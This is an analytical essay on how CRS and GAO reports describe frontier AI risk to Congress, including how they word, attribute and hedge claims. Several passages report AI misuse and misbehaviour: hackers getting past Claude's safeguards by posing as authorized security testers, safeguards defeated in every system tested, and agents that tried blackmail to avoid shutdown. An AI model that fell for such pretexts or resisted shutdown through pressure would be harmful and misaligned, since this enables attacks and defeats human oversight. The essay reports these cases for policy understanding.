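# How the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office Describe Advanced AI Risk to Congress

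## What CRS and GAO are and the rules they write under

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are nonpartisan agencies of the US Congress. CRS is a department of the Library of Congress and provides research and analysis to members, committees and their staff. GAO is Congress's auditor. It checks how federal agencies spend money and run programs, and since 2002 it has also written reports that explain new technologies. Neither agency makes law or regulates anyone.

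Both agencies now publish on artificial intelligence (AI), including the possibility that very capable systems could cause large-scale harm. They write about it much as they do about farm policy or submarines, cautiously attributing contested claims to others and presenting policy options side by side. Nobody appears to have tested whether this style gives readers in Congress an accurate idea of what experts believe about AI, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the documents themselves, surveys of experts, studies of congressional staff, experiments on balanced reporting and old disputes over neutrality. The agencies' rules matter in interpreting this evidence because a sentence that looks like an analyst's judgment about AI may only reflect house style.

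### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, so lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models have to define which models count, for instance by the amount of computation used to train them.

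Catastrophic risk is the chance that the misuse or malfunction of AI will cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. In misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. In a malfunction, AI causes harm that no one intended. The term covers both the likelihood and the size of the harm, so two experts can agree on how bad an outcome would be and still disagree greatly about whether it will happen.

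Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An ordinary fault does not count if the operator can switch the system off and repair it. The worry is that a system could get around its operators, perhaps by hiding what it does or copying itself elsewhere. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

None of these terms is a subject heading in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CRS's index of its AI work. The version of November 20, 2026 has twelve headings, including elections, patents and health care. A congressional aide who wants to read about severe risks has to look under the general overview, biology or defense.

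### The Congressional Research Service

Congress created the forerunner of CRS, the Legislative Reference Service, in 1914 to compile indexes and digests of law. It added analysis to the job in 1946, and in 1970 it gave the service its present name and a bigger analytical role. CRS is governed by section 166 of title 2 of the US Code, published in govinfo's *Title 2—The Congress*. The section requires analysts to work "without partisan bias". It also requires the Librarian of Congress to allow CRS "complete research independence" and to hire its staff without regard to political affiliation.

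A committee can ask CRS to help it assess whether to enact a bill, what the bill would probably do, and what alternatives might achieve the same result. Individual members can also ask for research. CRS may also write on its own initiative, in anticipation of requests, and most reports begin with an analyst's own idea, according to *What is a CRS report?*, an explainer on an independent site that republishes them. So whether CRS writes about a given AI risk depends largely on what analysts and their managers expect Congress to want.

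CRS does not recommend policies. This restriction comes from agency policy and custom rather than section 166, which charges analysts with helping committees to determine "the advisability of enacting such proposals". Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist who worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006, cited a 1945 hearing on the point in his testimony to Congress, *Statement by Louis Fisher for the Committee on House Administration* (2019). Ernest Griffith, the head of the reference service, had promised studies "without bias and without recommendations". Luther Evans, the chief assistant librarian, disagreed, comparing the service's experts to a physician who has to give a diagnosis. Griffith then conceded that an expert would be free to give an opinion, with reasons.

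CRS today lists five core values as its standards, promising work that is authoritative, confidential, nonpartisan, objective and timely. Its director, Karen Donfried, called them "our promise to you" at a June 2026 hearing, which the Committee on House Administration summarized in *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service and AI*. The Library of Congress says on its website that CRS "examines all sides of an issue". An internal CRS policy on what staff may publish elsewhere refers to "obligatory standards of objectivity and balance".

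CRS's director and analysts have disagreed about what an analyst should do when one side of a debate is stronger than the other. In January 2004, Daniel Mulhollan, then the director, told staff that CRS must avoid "even the appearance that we have our own agenda as an agency". He also warned that if analysts got a reputation for supporting one position, the other side would distrust CRS. The text is in the Federation of American Scientists article *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*. Within days, analysts objected in *CRS Standards for Analysis* (2004) that earlier guidance had told them to take a position when necessary and not merely to report both sides.

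In R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*, former CRS analyst Kevin Kosar distinguishes neutrality, which means writing "On the one hand X, on the other hand Y", from objectivity, which means reporting where the facts and analysis point. The two conflict only when the evidence is lopsided, and then a rule about appearances pushes an analyst to present the sides as more even than they are. The complaint continued after 2004. FAS's *Does CRS Need to “Recalibrate Its Objectivity”?* (2018) reproduces part of a letter in which current and former analysts wrote that on some controversial topics CRS had become "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions". These are critics' accounts, and the agency has changed directors twice since. It is hard to tell from outside how tightly the 2004 rule binds someone writing about AI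 now.

CRS reviews drafts internally. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, from the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast, quotes 2019 testimony by the president of the CRS staff union, who said drafts go to peers, supervisors, division management and a central Review Office. Her list includes no outside experts, though the statute lets CRS hire them by contract. She also said that reviewers had in some cases stopped analysts from synthesizing the evidence themselves and told them to stick to what others had said. She was airing grievances against management and didn't say how many cases there were, so we can't tell from her testimony how common this was. But such instructions could explain why CRS reports often use attributed claims, which are statements that an analyst assigns to others ("some researchers argue") instead of making them in the agency's own voice.

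CRS produces several types of products. The descriptions in the table draw on CRS's *About Site & FAQs*, infoDOCKET's *More Types of Congressional Research Service CRS Reports Added to Official Congress.gov* (2019) and Duke Law's library guide, *Sources for CRS Reports* (2019). The examples are titles from the AI index, with long ones shortened.

| Product | What it is | Example on AI | Who may read it |
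|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A fuller treatment, from several pages to more than a hundred | *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* | Congress and the public |
| In Focus | A two-page briefing on one subject | *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Congress and the public |
| Insight | A short analysis of a narrow or fast-moving issue | *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* | Congress and the public |
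| Legal Sidebar | A brief note on a legal development | *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law* | Congress and the public |
| Confidential memorandum or briefing | An answer to one office's question | Not public | The office that asked |

Before 2018, CRS reports reached the public unevenly, often through private sites that collected them. In March 2018, Congress provided for equal access to the reports in section 154 of that year's Legislative Branch Appropriations Act. CRS released its nonconfidential written products to the public that September, according to testimony by Mary Mazanec, then its director, in Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2020). It added two more product types, the two-page In Focus and the Insight, in March 2019.

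CRS warns that these documents are not designed to cover the academic literature comprehensively and that they cover only issues within the scope of congressional deliberation, so they may not show the full state of expert opinion. CRS also labels each one "new", "updated" or "archived", and warns that an archived document has not been updated since its date, which can matter a lot for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

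### The Government Accountability Office

GAO begins work when committees or members of Congress ask for it, when a statute requires it, or when the Comptroller General, who heads the agency, starts it on his own authority. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) sets out different rules for two kinds of product.

In an audit, GAO staff examine an agency or a program. If they find a problem, they can formally recommend a specific action, and GAO then tracks the recommendation until closing it. They can also present "matters for congressional consideration" to Congress. In a technology assessment, GAO staff explain what a technology does, how mature it is, and what benefits and problems it may bring. If they address policy, they offer policy options, which GAO defines as a menu of actions that policymakers could take. "Policymakers" here includes Congress, federal agencies, standards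 bodies, and companies.

Under GAO's explicit neutrality rule, the policy options in a technology assessment "do not endorse a particular course of action", and the team may not rank them overall. The question that frames the options, which GAO calls the policy objective, must not favor one answer either. In an assessment of AI in health care, for example, the question was which options could help maximize the benefits and mitigate the challenges of tools that augment patient care. The team may compare options on cost, legal implications, size of effect, degree of uncertainty or possible unintended consequences, and so show that one serves a given goal better than another. The final list shows which options GAO thought worth considering, but not which one its staff would choose.

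This restraint applies only to policy. GAO's standards of evidence cover every product, and its analysts can state facts bluntly when they think the evidence is good. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short explainer on the malicious use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), states that "no current generative AI systems are immune to such misuse". It closes with open questions for policymakers, such as what actions federal agencies and businesses need in order to reduce the risk. In the CRS dispute, by contrast, critics complained that analysts would not weigh the facts either.

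Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, asked GAO to try technology assessment in 2002 and made the function permanent in 2008. In 2018 appropriators encouraged GAO to give it a more prominent home, and on January 29, 2019 the agency created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, mostly by combining existing staff and functions. According to GAO, by that November the team had 59 people with master's degrees or doctorates, 56 of whom had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The team covers subjects as varied as 5G networks and regenerative medicine, so it relies on outsiders for any one subject.

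GAO finds many of the experts it consults through the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a scientific advisory body. GAO's plan for the new team describes a standing contract, in place since 2001, under which the Academies help identify experts and convene meetings (GAO 2019). For its 2018 assessment of AI, GAO brought together people from industry, government, universities and nonprofit groups. The handbook directs teams to consult experts early and to watch for conflicts of interest and bias.

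Staff from across GAO then review the draft, and the team can send it to outside experts and to the federal agencies that supplied information. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices, also describes this process. Some reviewers may have advised on the study's design. They are well placed to catch errors but less likely to object to the study's question or the mix of people invited. Even so, GAO's procedure gives specialists outside the agency a regular chance to object before publication, which the CRS review chain does not.

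### Memoranda and briefings

Much of what the two agencies tell Congress is never published. In fiscal year 2024, CRS wrote about 2,500 confidential memoranda, compared with roughly 1,000 new reports, according to First Branch Forecast. Donfried assured members at the 2026 hearing that "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." In *At CRS, Confidentiality is an End in Itself*, Aftergood (2015) criticized CRS for taking confidentiality to absurd lengths but acknowledged that it lets an office explore a sensitive or unpopular idea without committing itself. GAO also gives informal briefings at short notice and lists AI among the subjects.

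An analyst who answers a single office has less reason to worry about how the other party will read the answer. Private advice on AI may therefore well be franker than published advice, or it may be much the same. Outsiders cannot check which is true, and any study of the public documents covers only part of what CRS and GAO tell Congress about advanced AI.

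## How CRS publications describe frontier models and severe risks

On November 20, 2026, CRS listed 75 products on AI, including two-page briefings and videos. None of the titles contains the word "catastrophic", "existential", "frontier" or "risk". A few titles concern misuse, such as hacking. Only two point to the safety or control of advanced AI in general: a legal note on antitrust law and collaboration on AI safety, and a briefing on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. CRS has ten products on data centers and other infrastructure.

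Both products on safety and control are recent. In the Congressional Research Service's April 2026 version of the list, the general category still opened with a video and a 2025 report on regulation. The list leaves out products that mention AI only briefly, so an aide might find something on severe risk in an unlisted report, such as one about biodefense.

CRS analysts mostly discuss severe risks in publications about other subjects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laurie Harris's general report on AI law, touches on them in its introduction. Harris and colleagues describe frontier models in *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing on the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler cover hacking in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), which concerns AI that can carry out multistep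 tasks with little supervision. Todd Kuiken covers biological misuse in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which CRS rewrote between July and November. Two 2023 reports, Kuiken's *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* and Harris's general overview of AI, show how CRS wrote about these dangers when chatbots were new.

Close reading can show what CRS analysts chose to emphasize, but not what a congressional aide concludes from it. Counting words is even cruder. The word "existential" appears once in the May 2026 version of the Anthropic briefing, and only because the briefing quotes Anthropic on the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. CRS had cut the quotation by October. A document may also omit a risk simply because of its subject; for example, a two-page briefing on a contract dispute has no need to cover human extinction.

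The table lists the main passages on severe risk. The last column shows what immediately follows each one, because readers will probably remember a risk longer if the analyst explains it than if the analyst only mentions it.

| Product | Risk | Who makes the claim | Wording | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, June 2025 | Dangerous AI behavior | Proponents of regulation | AI "might function dangerously or unpredictably" | A standards body's definition of safe AI |
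| Same | AI that does not share human goals | CRS | The technical challenges "remain" | A quotation from a Stanford report |
| Same | Existential risk | The Stanford report | Waiting "may be too late" | Policymakers may aim to support innovation and protect privacy |
| Same | Weapons and attacks on infrastructure | A vetoed California bill | "specified critical harms" | A Colorado consumer protection law |
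| *Federal Government and Anthropic*, October 2026 | Weak safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | "vulnerabilities in every system" | Anthropic's limited release of a model that can exploit software flaws |
| *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, February 2026 | Large cyberattacks | CRS | Groups "could potentially perform" them | The usual targets of espionage |
| Same | Espionage run by AI | Anthropic, then CRS | "allegedly"; "first documented case" | Doubts from "some researchers" |
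| *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, November 2026 | Biological and chemical misuse | "Some researchers" | AI "may be repurposed and misused" | Congress may continue to assess AI's effects on science |
| Same | AI that increases a person's biological skills | CRS | Benefits and risks "can include" it | AI designs "may not be viable" |
| Same | Loss of control | OpenAI and Anthropic | An item in each company's list of risks | A prize for defeating safeguards; the layout of Anthropic's proposal |
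| *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, 2023 | More people with dangerous skills | CRS | AI "can lower technical and knowledge barriers" | Beneficial uses, alongside concerns |
| CRS overview of AI, 2023 | Cyber and biological weapons | The head of RAND, named in a footnote | "grave security challenges" | A new section, on AI laws |

CRS is fairly willing to say in its own voice what AI can do or what problem researchers have yet to solve, but it rarely says how bad the result could be. It takes "grave" from a hearing witness, "existential" from Stanford and "catastrophic" (in the biosecurity briefing) from Anthropic. A reader can therefore learn that a capability exists but not whether CRS's analysts think it matters much.

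### The general report on regulation

An aide who wants one document on AI policy will probably open *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The copy on Congress.gov still has its original date of June 4, 2025, so it predates the Trump administration's 2026 actions on frontier models.

In the summary, Harris gives "bias and inaccuracies in AI-generated output" as examples of the problems that AI may cause. She does not mention weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The only national security argument in the summary is against regulation. Opponents of broad rules assert that these would slow American innovation, which could harm the economy and national security.

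In the introduction, Harris writes in CRS's own voice that AI is neither inherently good nor bad. Its benefits include faster research and better responses to cybersecurity incidents, and its risks include job losses, harm to civil liberties and loss of privacy. She reports that proponents of regulation want to reduce the risk from systems that might behave dangerously or unpredictably, prevent discrimination and settle who is liable for errors. Opponents reply that existing laws can handle such risks. She does not say what a dangerous system might do, so it is hard to judge whether the opponents are right. Existing law may well be adequate for a biased hiring tool but not for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

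Harris comes closest to discussing loss of control in a sentence about what researchers call alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. She writes that the challenge of ensuring that systems "align with human goals and values" remains, and that researchers are still working on reliable solutions. She doesn't attribute this to "some researchers" or soften it with "may". But she doesn't say what might happen if a very capable system were misaligned, so a reader new to the subject could think she means chatbots that offend people. Her footnote cites a World Economic Forum article, not technical research.

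Harris then quotes Florence G'sell's 2024 study of governance options for generative AI, published by Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. G'sell argues that governments cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to avoid "existential or unacceptable risk". Harris introduces the passage as a summary of how its authors see the debate. She does not explain what "existential" means, how AI could pose such a risk or how many experts worry about it. She goes on to say policymakers may want to support innovation and protect privacy and civil rights.

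Harris is more specific when she describes state legislation. California's governor vetoed a bill, S.B. 1047, that would have made developers test certain large models before releasing them. It would also have let the state attorney general sue over "critical harms". Harris's examples are harm from the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This is a clear, short description of what many people mean by catastrophic misuse, but it appears in a parenthesis about a failed bill, and Harris doesn't say whether the legislators' fears were justified.

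This CRS report is about regulation, and Harris has to cover federal law, the states, Britain, the European Union and China, so she can't review the evidence on every harm. But the argument for regulating frontier models in particular depends heavily on severe harms. If the report mentions those harms only in a quotation and a parenthesis, the proponents' case looks weaker than the one they make.

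### Frontier models and the British tests

CRS defines frontier models as "the most advanced foundation models", and foundation models as general-purpose models that are trained on large datasets and can be used for many applications. Under this definition, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how advanced it is relative to other models, not on the computing power used to train it or on whether it has dangerous capabilities.

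That's enough for a briefing about a contract dispute, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want special rules for frontier models. The usual reason is that each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not, and some of those things are dangerous. Executive Order 14409 is closer to this idea. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order uses a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it counts as a "covered" frontier model.

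CRS cites one set of government tests, in which the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated frontier systems in areas that matter for national security and public safety. The institute reported that safeguards were improving, but that it had found "vulnerabilities in every system" it tested. CRS attributes this finding to the institute and reports it without qualifiers such as "may" or "some argue."

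CRS offers the result as an example of the "potential limitations" of frontier models. The phrase is misleading because readers are more likely to take it to mean that the models aren't capable enough. The institute had found that people could get around each model's safeguards and make it do things its developer had tried to prevent, such as helping with a weapon. CRS does not say what the testers got the models to do, so the reader cannot tell how serious the vulnerabilities were.

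The briefing improved as CRS revised it. The May version dated the British study to December 2024, which made a five-month-old finding look 17 months old. By October CRS had corrected the date to December 2025. The May version also cited Stanford's 2025 AI Index for the claim that complex reasoning was still a challenge for AI. By October CRS had removed that sentence and added that some studies described limitations "particularly regarding safety risks". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported on what seems to be an intermediate version, released on July 31.

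The October version also covers events that make the danger more concrete. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because, Anthropic said, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, then lifted them after 18 days. CRS writes that some analysts thought the controls were meant to keep the Chinese government from getting access to Mythos, while others worried that the department's opaque reversal would make the industry harder to invest in. Most of the briefing deals with contracts, lawsuits, revenue and competition, including how the dispute affected Anthropic.

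### Hacking

CRS is most direct about cyberattacks. Theohary and Sayler write, without attributing the claim to anyone, that agentic AI lets attackers do work that would normally take "teams of sophisticated hackers", such as analyzing target systems, writing code to exploit them and searching through stolen data. They add that agents do this work faster and more efficiently than people.

They become cautious again when they turn from what AI can do to the harm it might cause. They write that state-sponsored groups and less sophisticated criminals "could potentially perform large-scale attacks", using two hedges where one would have been enough. They give one sentence to the most serious possibility, that attackers may use AI to disrupt essential services, and don't say which services or how likely this is.

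Theohary and Sayler then describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted around 30 organizations using Anthropic's model Claude. They got past its safeguards partly by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing authorized tests. They allegedly automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. People reportedly stepped in only for strategic decisions such as choosing targets and approving the removal of data.

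CRS calls the campaign Anthropic reported the "first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack", without attributing that description to anyone else. It then says that some researchers question whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as the company said. CRS is right to mention these doubts, because nearly everything in the account comes from Anthropic. But if the researchers are right about autonomy, it isn't clear that AI orchestrated the attack. CRS does not name them or give their reasons, so readers cannot judge whether the description or the objection is correct.

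CRS updated the briefing again in July 2026. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, wrote in its summary of the new version that such groups "could now conduct" large-scale attacks. This is firmer than the February wording, but the change may have come from Legis1 rather than CRS.

CRS may be more direct about cybersecurity because it had an incident to describe and results to cite. For example, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had run a two-year contest in which AI agents sometimes found and fixed software flaws faster than human teams. If this is the reason, CRS's hedges follow the evidence to some extent, as they should. They are also a poor guide to how worried experts are about harms that have not happened yet.

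### Biological misuse

The biosecurity briefing shows most clearly how CRS revises its wording, because Kuiken's text of July 16, 2026 and the November 16 update share most of their sentences. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | July 16 | November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in drug design | AI "could be used" | AI "is being used" |
| What AI can do in biology | "These potential capabilities" | "These capabilities" |
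| Misuse of AI to make harmful compounds | Some researchers argue it "could" happen | Some researchers argue it "may" happen |
| Dangerous DNA that screening might miss | "Of particular note, some argue" | "These could include" |
| Doubts about AI's abilities in biology | A general statement and a quotation from a Nobel laureate | The general statement only |
| Evidence that users get past safeguards | None | A September report from Anthropic |
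| AI that increases a person's skills | Not mentioned | Mentioned, with the term "uplift" |
| AI designs that do not work | "and therefore may not actually present" risks | "and may not actually present" risks |
| Loss of control | In two company frameworks | Unchanged |

The change from "could be used" to "is being used" concerns drug design, not weapons, and is easy to read too much into. CRS was catching up with ordinary scientific practice, and the July version already described researchers using AI to design new chemical structures. For misuse, CRS kept "some researchers argue" and changed "could" to "may", a shift small enough to be an editor's preference.

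Two other changes matter more. By November, CRS had cut a quotation from the chemist Jennifer Doudna, without giving a reason. In July, Kuiken had quoted her after remarking that some people play down AI's current abilities in biology. Doudna had said in an interview that she was not seeing chatbots come up with "a brand-new idea". The briefing is more even-handed without the quotation. She was the only expert Kuiken named on either side, while the people who worried about misuse were "some life sciences researchers" and similar groups. Doudna was also talking about innovation, and a person who wants to cause harm does not need a new idea if an old pathogen is enough.

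CRS also added evidence from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that people had used its models in ways that got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out users from certain regions. CRS is careful to note that these people were "working scientists" and that Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm.

The closing discussion in the November text could leave readers too reassured about AI's biological risks. CRS now writes that the benefits and risks of AI can include "uplift", meaning that a model increases a person's knowledge or skills in biology. The next sentence begins with "However" and can read as a reply, cautioning that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may not present a risk at all. That is true of designs, since someone has to make and test a new DNA sequence before anyone knows whether it works. But the worry about uplift is that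 a model might help an unskilled person produce a pathogen that scientists already know is dangerous, which doesn't require the model to invent a new one.

CRS also states this reason for doubt without attribution, whereas it attributes the main claim about misuse to "some researchers". The difference is understandable, because hardly any biologist would dispute that designs can fail, while the likelihood of misuse is contested. Even so, the wording makes the reassuring point sound like a fact and the worrying one like an opinion.

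CRS never says how many people a biological attack could harm. It refers to "compounds of concern" and "sequences of concern", and it uses the word "pandemic" only when giving the title of a government policy.

Kuiken's longer 2023 report gives a concrete example of how someone could turn a useful tool to a harmful purpose, and the 2026 briefing has nothing comparable. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took an AI model for drug development and retrained it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their thresholds. These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The experiment concerned chemical weapons, and the results were computer predictions, so the point about viability applies to them.

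Kuiken also wrote in 2023, in CRS's own voice, that AI and related technologies can lower skill and knowledge barriers and so give more people certain capabilities. Later in the same summary, he treated AI's effect on those barriers as a matter of debate. He quoted a warning from the US intelligence agencies that AI and biotechnology were developing too fast for companies and governments to "prevent dangerous outcomes".

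The 2023 report runs to 18 pages and the later document to two, most of which cover policy, so the difference between them does not show that CRS became less worried between 2023 and 2026. CRS also updated the later document quickly. In July, Kuiken wrote that CRS could not determine whether the White House had replaced two older biosecurity policies. The White House issued a new policy on DNA screening on November 5, and CRS had described it by November 16. An aide reading the two-page document would have to open the 2023 report, which is still on CRS's list, to find the toxic-molecule experiment.

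### Loss of control and extinction

The CRS biosecurity briefing also mentions loss of control twice. It reports that OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 for managing several kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that Anthropic proposed a policy for governments in June that covered four kinds, also including loss of control. These are the only uses of the phrase in the four briefings from 2026 on biosecurity, cyberattacks, Anthropic and Executive Order 14409. "Catastrophic" occurs once in the four, in a quotation from Anthropic's proposal, and "extinction" does not occur.

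CRS does not explain what losing control of an AI system would involve. After OpenAI's list, it describes a contest in which OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. After Anthropic's list, it describes how the proposal is organized. The omission makes sense in a briefing on biosecurity, but no product on CRS's list has a title indicating that loss of control is its topic.

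In the cyberattack briefing, Theohary and Sayler write about AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision, but they treat this independence as something that attackers and defenders can use. They do not raise the possibility that an agent might act against the wishes of the people running it, though the briefing would have been a natural place to do so. They call artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities, "theoretical", and mention it because Congress told the Defense Department to set up a committee to study the path toward it.

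The biosecurity briefing attributes concern about loss of control only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may lead some readers to discount it. In her 2023 overview, Harris noted that some analysts thought technology firms were asking for regulation to protect their own interests. An aide who agrees has a reason to discount a warning that comes only from AI companies. Independent researchers also worry about loss of control, but the briefing does not mention their concern.

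CRS said little about extinction when the subject first became prominent, either. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a CRS briefing of June 9, 2023, mentions neither. It covers false information, bias, jobs and competition. The briefing came out ten days after the statement, so the analysts may have finished it too early to address the statement.

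In the overview that CRS published on August 4, Harris included voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House on July 21. She left out the earlier open letter and extinction statement, so timing does not explain their absence. Her section on benefits and risks dealt with bias, false content, jobs and systems that cannot explain their decisions. She mentioned that models had shown capabilities that researchers had not discovered or thought to test for, but did not say why that might be dangerous.

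The gravest passage in the overview quotes Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, who told a Senate committee in March 2023 that the country was unprepared for "grave security challenges" from AI, including new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. Harris quotes him at the end of her discussion of national security, naming him only in a footnote, and then turns to existing laws. In one line of a list of pending bills, she mentions proposals to keep AI out of decisions about using nuclear weapons and proposals on workplace surveillance.

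CRS could reasonably have left out the extinction statement, which was one sentence long and offered no evidence. CRS writes about issues that Congress is considering, and none of the bills that Harris described was about extinction. But many prominent scientists signed the statement, and CRS could have reported that fact about expert opinion without endorsing the statement, using a phrase such as "some researchers argue."

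CRS's November 2026 list no longer includes the 2023 overview. For a written general introduction, an aide can read the briefing on generative AI, which CRS updated in April 2025, or the June 2025 report on regulation.

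## What GAO's technology assessments, audits and tests report

GAO gathers evidence about AI in three ways. For a technology assessment, its staff read research and company documents and interview experts. For an audit, they compare federal agencies' actions with the requirements in laws and official guidance. In 2026, GAO also published the results of its own tests of commercial AI systems.

Each method can answer only some questions. An interview with an AI developer shows only what the developer is willing to tell GAO about its safeguards. An audit can establish that an agency never wrote a required plan, but an agency that writes every plan on time can still miss a serious danger. A test can show that a safeguard failed, but not how likely a real attack is. Because all of this work is published under GAO's name, a busy aide who reads "GAO found" may give interviews, audits and tests the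 same weight.

### Technology assessments and Spotlights

GAO began a series on generative AI in June 2024 with *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications*, an introduction to the subject. The next two reports deal more with risk. *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024) covers how companies train and protect their models. *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) covers energy use, water use and harm to people.

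GAO also publishes two-page explainers called Spotlights, which take three months to produce, according to GAO's update on its services to Congress (2025). They include *AI Agents* (2025) and *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025). GAO's newest full assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), came out on November 20, 2026.

The table compares the five products that deal with risk. For the two marked "summary", it covers GAO's summary of findings.

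| Product | GAO's sources | Main risks | Loss of control or mass-casualty misuse | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment, October 2024 | Eight developers, their documents, a federal technical report, outside experts | False or biased output, attacks on models, tampering with training data | Developers say they test for autonomous replication and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Whether the developers' practices work |
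| Environmental and human effects, April 2025 (summary) | The International Energy Agency, for electricity use | Five risks to people, including unsafe systems; use of energy and water | National security risks, without details | How large most of the effects are |
| AI agents, September 2025 | One listed reference and several unnamed studies | Unnoticed mistakes, misuse, job losses | Agents that tried blackmail to avoid shutdown | How to evaluate agents properly |
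| Malicious use, December 2025 | A federal technical report, an academic study, unnamed researchers | Weapons advice, cyberattacks, self-harm, fake images | Weapons advice, with no estimate of the harm | How far AI systems follow existing guidelines |
| AI and cybersecurity, November 2026 (summary) | Research, agency documents, interviews, a multi-day expert meeting, industry reports of attacks | Faster and larger cyberattacks, weaknesses in defenders' AI tools | Threats to water, energy and other essential services | How to measure a model's ability to attack or defend |

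GAO based the October 2024 report mainly on what AI companies told it. It interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, all of which had made voluntary commitments on AI risk to the White House in 2023. It also read the companies' technical papers and model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. GAO used these documents and a 2023 executive order to list common industry practices, including benchmark tests, red teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave before outsiders do) and monitoring after release.

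The list therefore describes what developers say they do. GAO acknowledges that it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices". But this caveat comes after the key takeaways, which list the practices without it. An aide who reads only the takeaways learns that companies red-team their models and may assume that GAO checked whether this helps.

One sentence in the report bears on loss of control. Several developers told GAO that they test for autonomous replication, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and hacking ability. Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers without a person's help, which could make it very hard to shut down. GAO doesn't define the term or report any test results.

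GAO covers weapons almost as briefly. It writes that a model's unintended outputs could have significant consequences and gives two examples: explicit images of an unwilling person and instructions for making weapons. Both are serious, but GAO does not distinguish between them, even though only the second could lead to mass casualties.

The experts GAO consulted were more critical of the companies. They said that an attacker doesn't need advanced programming knowledge to get around a model's safeguards. One said that developers may not use teams of specialists to evaluate every model, and GAO also cites an expert who said that companies have become less open about training data. GAO itself adds that developers may not advertise their models' limitations when they release a new version. But GAO credits several points to "an expert" without giving a name or field, so readers can't tell whether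 the expert's view is common or unusual. CRS briefings that cite "some researchers" have the same problem.

The developers gave GAO only general information about their training data and said the rest was proprietary. GAO concluded that without details it could not evaluate how well the companies' processes for selecting data worked. GAO audits federal agencies and doesn't regulate companies, so for a report like this one it depends on what developers choose to share.

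By April 2025, GAO was mainly emphasizing uncertainty. It wrote that the benefits and risks of generative AI, including the effects on the environment and on people, "are unknown or unclear". It said that firm statements about the human risks are difficult to make because the technology changes quickly and private developers don't disclose some key technical information.

GAO gives both reasons in the same sentence and doesn't say how much of the uncertainty each explains, but they leave Congress with different options. Congress could ask companies for information they already have, but if the technology changes too fast for anyone to know its effects, it can only wait or pay for more research. "Unclear" can also mislead readers who take it to mean "probably small", because a risk that nobody has measured could be large.

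Missing data limited GAO's environmental findings. GAO cites an estimate that data centers used about 4 percent of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6 percent in 2026. It could not say how much of this electricity went to generative AI, because companies generally don't report the figures. The summary has no comparable estimate for the risks to people.

The summary explains only one of the five human risks, "unsafe systems", which may produce inaccurate information or undesirable content, or enable malicious behavior. This category is so broad that it could include both a chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine and one that helps a terrorist. The summary also says that generative AI may create or increase national security risks, but it does not specify whether GAO means espionage, false news or biological weapons.

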